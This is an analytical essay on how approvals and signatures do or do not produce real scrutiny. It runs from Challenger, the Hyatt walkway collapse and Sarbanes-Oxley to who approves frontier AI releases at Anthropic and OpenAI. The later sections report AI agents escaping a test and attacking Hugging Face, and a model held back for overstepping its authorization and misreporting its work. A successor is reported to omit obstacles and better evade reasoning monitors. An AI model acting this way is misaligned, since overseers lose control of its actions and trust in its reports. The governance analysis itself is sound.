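The two results conflict less than they appear to. Ontario's data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved some lives there, but the data rule out a halving of the odds. The original study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same year may have contributed to its result. Later research has been mixed too, and a review of 25 studies is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

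The most useful lesson for official approvals is that compliance figures show only whether checklists were completed. A ministry that asks for completed checklists will get them, but it needs other evidence to find out whether anyone did the checks.

### Measuring examination

Review time is the easiest such evidence to collect, and it is better at exposing careless approvals than at confirming careful ones. Nobody can study 2,700 words in 46 seconds, but a long review may only mean that the file was open. One refused application in Utah apparently stayed open for 126 days, and the judge was surely not reading it throughout. If managers set a minimum of ten minutes, some approvers will open the file and do something else until the time is up.

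Refusal rates are most useful for comparing people who receive similar files. If five engineers each review 200 designs, and four reject between 8 and 12 each while the fifth rejects none, someone should check the fifth's approvals. A refusal target would make the measure less reliable, because an approver could meet it by rejecting files at random.

Planted errors measure examination more directly. Suppose a court administrator slips 20 flawed applications into a judge's queue over a year and the judge catches 15. The administrator can estimate her detection rate at 75% without knowing how many of the real applications were flawed. With only 20 tests, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The administrator must withdraw each planted application before anyone acts on it, since a fake warrant could send armed police to a real address.

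Errors planted to test approvers have to resemble the ones that matter. A judge who always notices a missing date may still approve a DNA test that has nothing to do with the alleged crime. Some tests should instead remove information, to see whether the approver notices that it is missing.

An aircraft's safety case needs approval too rarely for a test spread over a year, but an organisation can plant several errors in a copy of one large document. Suppose it plants ten, and a reviewer finds six of them and 12 real errors. If she finds real errors at the same 60% rate, the document had about 20 real errors, and she missed about eight. This estimate will be too low if the real errors are harder to find than the planted ones. For example, the document may omit a danger that nobody in the organisation has thought of.

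## Power to refuse and responsibility for the signature

An official who finds a flaw in a file can act on it only if she has the power to refuse, meaning that her refusal would stop or change the decision. Formal authority depends only on what the rules say, so an official can have it without this power. If county regulations require the chief engineer's signature before a bridge opens, she has formal authority over the opening. But if the county executive can reassign her on Monday and get her deputy to sign on Tuesday, her refusal only delays the opening by a day. An official can also be liable without the power to refuse. The deputy may lose his licence if the bridge falls, although he had no more power than she did to keep it closed.

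### The launch of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Investigators blamed a leaking joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol had built for NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call that cold could stiffen the rings and make them seal too slowly. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F.

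George Hardy, a deputy director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, according to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programmes, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice, so at that point Thiokol had used its power to refuse.

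Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, and Boisjoly later testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund and Kilminster, then made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended the launch.

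Lund presented the original recommendation against launching. He later said that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening its managers found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Nobody could have, because the rings had held on earlier flights. An approver who must prove disaster in order to refuse has very little power to refuse, because evidence of danger nearly always falls short of proof.

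The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, denied that anyone had directed Thiokol to reconsider. Both accounts could be right, because a contractor can feel pressure to please a customer without receiving an order.

### The signature from Utah

Hardy asked Thiokol to put its new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, assumed he would have to sign it. He told the Presidential Commission that he had said he wouldn't, and that the document "would have to come from the plant". Kilminster, his immediate supervisor, signed it in Utah. According to McDonald's notes, which the Commission published with the hearings, he then waited at the fax machine for the signed page and delivered it to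 the NASA managers himself.

Retellings have simplified McDonald's famous refusal to sign. Decades later, he told The Commercial Dispatch that he had been the "responsible officer" and that refusing was the smartest decision he ever made. In 1986 he was less sure what the normal procedure was. He said that Kilminster usually signed the formal readiness documents, that later changes had been handled orally, and that nobody had overruled him. He had declined because he thought the engineers who held the data should make the recommendation. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a NASA manager also complained that McDonald had said nothing when the manager asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed.

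After the call, though, McDonald objected at length. He told Mulloy and another NASA manager that he would cancel the launch if he were the launch director, and that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They replied that these were not his problems, but they would pass on his concerns. They then phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and discussed the rough seas and the ice on the launch pad. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because he thought that question had been settled at his own level.

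Kilminster's signature helped keep the matter settled. At about five the next morning, William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that some people at Thiokol had wanted to wait for warmer weather. When asked why he had not told Aldrich or Jesse Moore, the NASA official in overall charge of the launch, Lucas said he had seen "a document signed by Mr. Kilminster" indicating that the temperature would not matter much. Lucas was outside the chain of officials who approved the launch, so he may have had other reasons for not telling them. But the document made a bitter argument look like agreement. It listed some of the concerns about cold and, to McDonald's surprise, gave no minimum temperature.

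Aldrich and Moore had the authority to stop the launch but did not know of Thiokol's objection, while the engineers, who knew all about it, had no such authority. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### When someone else will sign

Replacing a reluctant signer can be easy. Kilminster was senior to McDonald and signed regularly, so nobody had to break a rule or find a compliant deputy. The approvers in the previous section all had to sign, so each extra person added some chance of catching a defect. But when any one of several people may sign, adding more people makes a refusal less effective.

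Suppose three managers can each approve a launch, and each independently refuses an unsafe one 70% of the time. If one signature is enough, an unsafe launch is stopped only when all three refuse, which happens 34% of the time (0.7³). If all three signatures are required, a single refusal stops it, which happens 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Real organisations may do worse than 34%, because people seeking a signature can go straight to the manager most likely to give it.

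Requiring every signature also blocks safe launches. If each of the three managers refuses 5% of them, about 14% will be blocked. People also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A Missouri architect once refused to seal the plans for an office complex until the builder paid him another $17,000, so the builder hired an engineer to complete and seal them instead. A rule against replacing signers would have let the architect hold up the project until the builder paid what he asked.

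A better rule would let a substitute sign, but the file would show who had declined and why. The substitute would have to answer those reasons in writing, and both statements would go to the person with the final say. Under this rule, Aldrich would have received Boisjoly's objections along with Kilminster's recommendation. He might still have launched, but he would have known that he was choosing between two views. The rule would not help when people are too afraid to refuse.

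Two of the Challenger objectors did face consequences at work for speaking out. WABE's *Remembering Allan McDonald* recounts that twelve days after the accident, McDonald stood up in a closed hearing after a NASA official had glossed over the engineers' opposition, and told the commission about it. By May he and Boisjoly had new jobs that kept them away from NASA. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* quotes McDonald as saying, "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job." A Thiokol vice president insisted that the company had changed people's duties but demoted no one. The moves followed their testimony, so they are better evidence of the risk of talking to an inquiry than of the risk of withholding a signature, though they would probably still worry an engineer deciding whether to refuse.

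### The engineer's seal

One common answer to weak approvals is to make the signer personally liable. An engineer who could lose her career over a drawing has a reason to read it before she signs and to resist a manager who wants her to hurry. American states apply this idea to engineers through the professional seal, a personal stamp that has the force of a signature.

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. In the original design, six steel rods hung from the roof and passed through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one below it, so each walkway hung separately from the rods. The steel fabricator proposed a change that was easier to build. The rods from the roof would stop at the upper walkway, and a second set would hang the lower walkway from the upper one. That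 doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, which then had to support both walkways.

Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound without having done the necessary calculations. When a technician asked about it, he said it was "basically the same". His supervisor, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the structural drawings without reviewing a crucial one or making sure anyone else had. Even the original connections did not meet the city's building code.

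The engineers had a second chance to check the design after part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid their firm an additional fee to check the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory.

The state licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate. Gillum and Duncan argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, held that custom was no defence. State law gave an engineer a "non-delegable duty" for any project he sealed. Gillum could hand the work to others but remained responsible for it, including Duncan's mistakes. The statute let him attach a sealed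 statement limiting his responsibility to particular documents, but he had not done so. *Personal seal, how used*, in the Missouri Revised Statutes, still allows such a statement.

The case shows that a seal can establish who is responsible for a drawing. It is poor evidence that sealing makes engineers careful, because Gillum was already legally responsible for what he sealed and still sealed a drawing he had not reviewed. But a single disaster doesn't show that the rule fails, because nobody can count the engineers who did review their drawings for fear of losing their licences.

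Some invented figures suggest when fear of losing her licence should lead an engineer to do a proper review. Suppose she values the licence at $2 million, the review would take $1,500 worth of her time, and skipping it adds one chance in 10,000 that the structure will collapse and she will lose the licence. The expected loss from skipping the review is $200, so a purely selfish engineer skips it. If the board instead audits sealed drawings and catches one in 50 of those that nobody reviewed, the expected loss is $40,000, and she does the review.

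The court's ruling allows the second approach. It held that Gillum and Duncan could be disciplined as soon as their design went into the building, whether or not anything collapsed. Discipline is meant to protect the public, and the board did not have to prove the elements of a civil claim for damages. Civil litigants have still cited the decision to argue that a seal alone should make an engineer liable to them, according to the Missouri practice text *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*.

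### Chief executives and their accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, applied a similar idea to company accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company must each sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. Each states that he has reviewed the report and that, to his knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Both accept responsibility for the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report risks up to ten years in prison, or twenty if he does so wilfully.

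Gillum could not defend himself by saying he had not looked at the drawing, but a chief executive who truthfully says he did not know about a fraud has a good defence to the criminal charge. The difference is reasonable, because prison is a harsher penalty than losing a licence, and no one can personally check the sales of forty subsidiaries. But the defence weakens a chief executive's incentive to find out about fraud.

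Many chief executives address this by asking the managers below them to sign certificates too, and those managers may ask the people below them. These sub-certificates can help when the signer knows the facts directly, as a factory's controller knows whether it really shipped the goods in December. But if 40 units each send in a certificate and each is correct 98% of the time, all 40 are correct only about 45% of the time, assuming independence. The controller may also report to the manager whose bonus depends on the December figures, which leaves her little power to refuse to sign even though she has a duty to certify honestly.

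Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. His company, HealthSouth, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and all five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury in Alabama acquitted him on every count. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, found him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. His signature proved that he had certified the accounts, but both courts had to decide from other evidence what he knew.

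Studies of certification give mixed results. In the summer of 2002 the American securities regulator ordered executives of several hundred large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors hardly reacted, whether or not a company certified on time. Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified. Investors may value a personal oath more when a company's accounts are hard for outsiders to judge, as banks' accounts often are. But share prices reflect what investors believed, and investors could be reassured even by a worthless oath.

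Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies relied less on accounting estimates to make their earnings look better and more on real decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. This is consistent with executives having become more nervous about what they certified, since a chief executive can truthfully certify accounts that reflect a cut in research. But the Act also brought in tougher rules for auditors, and prosecutors were pursuing well-known executives at the time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the signature.

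### The act of signing

Liability is supposed to make people fear the consequences. A more appealing theory is that signing itself reminds people to be honest. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people who signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, gave more honest answers than those who signed at the end. One of the three experiments used mileage figures from a car insurer's customers. The result was popular with governments and businesses because moving a signature line costs almost nothing.

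In 2020 a team that included the original researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect, even in an experiment with more than 1,200 participants. The next year three other researchers showed on their blog, Data Colada, that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the original paper. The experiment therefore cannot be used to support Fuller's cautionary function, the idea that a solemn form makes people stop and think, although the failed replications do not rule out that some ceremonies make some people more honest.

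### Blame without control

A liable signer may protect herself instead of the public. An engineer worried about her licence can seal fewer drawings and disclaim the rest, and a chief executive can collect sub-certificates that he never reads. Hardy's request for a written recommendation may also have been defensive. McDonald thought the request abnormal, and it gave NASA a page showing that the contractor had agreed. Delaware's legislature acted on a related worry after *Van Gorkom* when it let companies shield their directors from damages for carelessness.

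The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, and so protect the system's reputation. She compares this operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the automatic controls cut the power holding a valve open, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was actually stuck open, yet much of the blame fell on the operators.

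An organisation can create the same position on purpose by requiring a signature from someone who cannot refuse. The deputy engineer who signs for the bridge on Tuesday is in that position, but Gillum was not, because he supervised Duncan, could have withheld his seal, and was president of the firm the owner paid for the second check. Kilminster's case is less clear. He had first declined to recommend the launch, and Mason, who was senior to him, had called for a management decision. But Hardy had said NASA would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, so a refusal from Kilminster would have mattered unless another manager had signed instead.

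The objection supports giving signers more control, not removing their names. An approval issued by "management" or "the review process" leaves nobody with a personal reason to read the file, and after an accident each participant can say that he relied on the others. The Missouri judges said their state's law was meant to place responsibility on a "known and identified" engineer. Naming an engineer also helps before an accident, because a worried technician knows whom to warn. At the Hyatt, a technician did raise the change in the rods with Duncan, the engineer in charge, who told him it made no real difference.

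## Who approves the release of a frontier AI model

In Missouri, an engineer's seal on a drawing identifies who is responsible for it. It is harder to find out who is responsible for the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assigns the decision to two company officers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divides it among an internal advisory group, company leaders and a committee of the nonprofit that oversees them. In 2026 the US government also began deciding who could use some new models, although its review of them was officially voluntary.

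### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It relies on Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the risk that remains. Each report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
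2. Other staff comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board.

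The board and the trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the two officers have made it. But they also see the staff's criticisms, which senior NASA officials did not see before they launched Challenger. The procedure does not cover a disagreement between the two officers, and a chief executive usually outranks a "designated member of staff".

The board and the trust must explicitly approve a report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If Anthropic found that a new model could seriously help someone build a weapon, but that a rival's model offered the same help, it would need the board and the trust to agree before relying on the comparison. The extra check makes sense because a company can use this argument to excuse doing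 almost anything its competitors do. But this requirement also gives the two officers a reason to conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, since they can approve that conclusion by themselves.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every release. A model launched between reports comes with a system card, a technical document about it. Anthropic adds a separate risk analysis at launch only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it publishes a Risk Report on 1 March and releases a slightly more capable model on 10 March, the next report may not cover that model until 1 September. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions in the meantime.

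### When outsiders review the report

Anthropic commits to a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that matters to the overall risk. The first condition is demanding, because either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI systems doing AI research must plausibly have helped double the rate of progress. The second is easier to defend, since outside experts can judge the report for themselves if the public version is nearly complete.

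The trust can also ask for a review of any Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic (2026) lists both powers among the changes it made in April. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

External reviewers' comments may arrive too late to affect the approval. The board and the trust normally receive the report after the two officers have approved it, and reviewers receive it within a week of them. Anthropic then asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments could appear more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

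Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer. This protects against a misleading report better than another executive's signature would, because some of those employees will have run the tests the report describes. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

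*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic has sometimes reported its own lapses. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible, but an approver who can propose a longer deadline after missing one is under less pressure than one whose deadlines someone else sets. The board has to approve such changes.

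### From a threshold to a judgment

In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy changed what the two officers have to decide. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its models to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. The company now has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and its stricter standards have become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

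It kept a narrower promise to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, assessed AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and recommended that Anthropic restore its commitments to pause and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. GovAI's analysts thought it better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice, though they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

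A fixed threshold makes it easier to refuse a release. An officer can point to a test result above the limit, much as Thiokol's engineers pointed to 53°F, without having to persuade the chief executive that he has misjudged the benefits to the world. But this works only if people can tell when a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its research thresholds, but said that reaching that conclusion required more subjective assessments than it would like.

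### Advice, decision and oversight at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 separates three roles. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. Those leaders can release a model even if the group, which has studied the evidence, objects. Removing that power would make less difference than it seems, however, because the group's members are also OpenAI leaders and share the company's interest in releasing the model.

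OpenAI's framework uses two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical capabilities in cyberattack, and it later confirmed the designation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a business, points out that the company had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level, and had not done so. OpenAI therefore chose Astra's safeguards without the standards the framework was supposed to contain. It did pause some of Astra's training and testing, and promised an update on 18 August. The coalition's conclusion that OpenAI improvised is an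 inference, but a fair one, because the framework did not yet specify the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for regulators and dated May 2026, covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Before deployment, the company tests whether a model has reached a new tier of risk and then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. If too much risk remains, it does not deploy the model without more safeguards. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved", a phrase that doesn't specify who approves it. For details of deployment governance, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its older framework.

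OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. This record could be more useful than a signature. For example, if OpenAI wrote that a model was safe to release because it could not find unknown software flaws without human help, anyone with access to the record could reopen the question as soon as the model found one without help.

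### Reviews before release

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a newer three-stage system. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in isolated computer environments. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring at first, and more on the model's own alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) as access widens.

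OpenAI says it has also introduced safety cases, the kind of structured argument that failed badly for the Nimrod aircraft, and that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Taken literally, this wording makes neither step compulsory, though it may just be loosely drafted.

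The new reviews respond to an incident that a release approval could not have prevented. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, based largely on OpenAI's disclosures, includes several decisions that looked minor at the time. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. Nobody was proposing to release these models, so the relevant approval was the decision to resume testing.

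It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier escapes or had any part in that decision. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

### The committee that asked for delays

The committee got its present position in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared social mission. In exchange, they secured 20 concessions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

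Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, described its power more modestly, telling Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases" until the company had taken certain measures. The committee then had four members, all directors of OpenAI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the year before, which people saw as making the committee more independent. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information that board receives about safety decisions.

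The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against Altman and the company. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

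Kolter testified to this under oath, and his account could be checked against OpenAI's records, but he has an interest in presenting his committee as effective. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted fixed. Still, the two delays are better evidence that the committee reads what it is given than any number of approvals, because a committee that approved everything unread would not ask for more data.

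The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have complied because the committee can stop a release, or because the requests were reasonable and easy to meet. Only a dispute would show which, and Kolter's testimony suggests there has not been one. The attorneys general secured an approval right over actions "relating to safety and security", but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks this phrase covers.

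The coalition also doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and although the Foundation had hired people to make grants, the coalition found no public evidence that it employs anyone to help them oversee the company. This is weak evidence, since the Foundation could have assigned staff without announcing it. The workload is a stronger reason for doubt, because someone has to check a safety case of hundreds of pages against the test results, and a director with another full-time job is unlikely to do it alone.

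The coalition also complained that every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter sat on the company's board. The agreements required a second independent director within a year. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, which appears to meet the requirement. His appointment gives the committee another expert, but he still depends on what the company shows him.

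### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI cited the decision as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards.

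In these statements, the company gives a reason for the decision but does not identify who made it. Kolter's committee may have insisted on it, or the company's leaders may have decided before the committee saw the model. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes forgo a release it had prepared, even while its chief rival is preparing to sell shares to the public. It is less clear that safety outweighed commercial interest, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product.

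OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's determination that the model is at the Critical level for cyberattack. It was the first model at the High level for AI self-improvement that OpenAI had released outside the company. OpenAI also disclosed that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

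The first of these results concerns the same kind of behaviour as one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have done much better than the withheld model but still worse than GPT-6 Astra, and only OpenAI can compare it with the withheld model. Outsiders can see that somebody judged the remaining fault acceptable in November, but they do not know what level would have been unacceptable.

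### What the rules require of the decision

Two sets of external rules shape this decision. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. The European Union's Code of Practice sets out how providers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. In OpenAI's account of how it complies with both, the company tests a model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, records its reasons and reports the results, without a regulator approving the release at any point.

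OpenAI treats its Frontier Governance Framework as the safety framework that SB 53 calls for, so it can face penalties under the Act if it breaks that framework. This makes the published procedure enforceable, but it also means that developers who promise more run a greater risk of penalties. A developer that commits to outside testing of every model breaks its framework if it skips the test once, while a developer that commits only to consider outside testing can comply without ever doing any.

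Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has responded to this incentive, and calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with third parties on evaluations, while under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The older framework also has the Safety Advisory Group determine whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it covers models used inside the company more fully. OpenAI says the new framework is meant to meet baseline legal requirements, while the older one covers practices that go further. Both accounts can be true. The difference between the frameworks matters most if OpenAI one day drops the practices that go beyond the legal minimum.

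OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its models in Europe, and the subsidiary's directors oversee the risks. Every six months, OpenAI must consider whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update in some cases, for example if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

California has meanwhile sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. Bonta had negotiated the agreement that preserved the Safety and Security Committee's powers, but he presumably no longer thinks the committee's oversight is enough.

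### Approval by phone call

US officials have gone further than any of these rules. According to a report by The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Altman told OpenAI staff in June 2026 that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. The government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Altman hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

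The request followed talks with two White House offices and probably stemmed from a recent executive order, which called for a voluntary review of new models. After OpenAI shared its plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Altman told staff that the company would prefer a different arrangement in the long term.

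Anthropic reportedly worked with the government to look for security flaws in Fable, the first public model in a class that the company had described as a cybersecurity risk. Officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plans, according to The Information, but the government forced the company to take the model offline after the launch. Anthropic released an updated version, Fable 5.1, in September.

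An official who approves customers one at a time is mainly judging whether each company can be trusted with the model, so a list of approved customers does not show whether the model is safe for general use. A bank may be a trustworthy customer for a model that would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal gang.

The government may also have had mixed motives. The Decoder infers that Fable's removal was partly due to a quarrel with the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. If the outlet is right, a company could lose permission to release a safe model, and could perhaps get permission to release a dangerous one by staying on good terms with officials. A published standard would make either outcome harder to hide.

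### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI says that by signing it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Those assessments would let outsiders help check the evidence behind a release, but would give them no say in whether the model is released.

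On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. GPT-6.2 Astra came out the next day, so work under these agreements can hardly have influenced its release.

Altman had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

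thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms in more detail. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI against office gossip, but it also lets the company under assessment decide whether some of the most revealing evidence reaches the public.

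None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. Transluce's, which comes closest, will begin with six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organisations intend to follow this in early 2027 with about eight weeks of further work, for which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions. If that happens, an outsider will be able to describe for the first time how OpenAI gets from test scores to an approval.

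### Models that stay inside the company

By late November both developers were discussing whether to release their next models at all. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Staff at both companies said that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never be released. Among other options, the companies were considering keeping future models inside their laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones.

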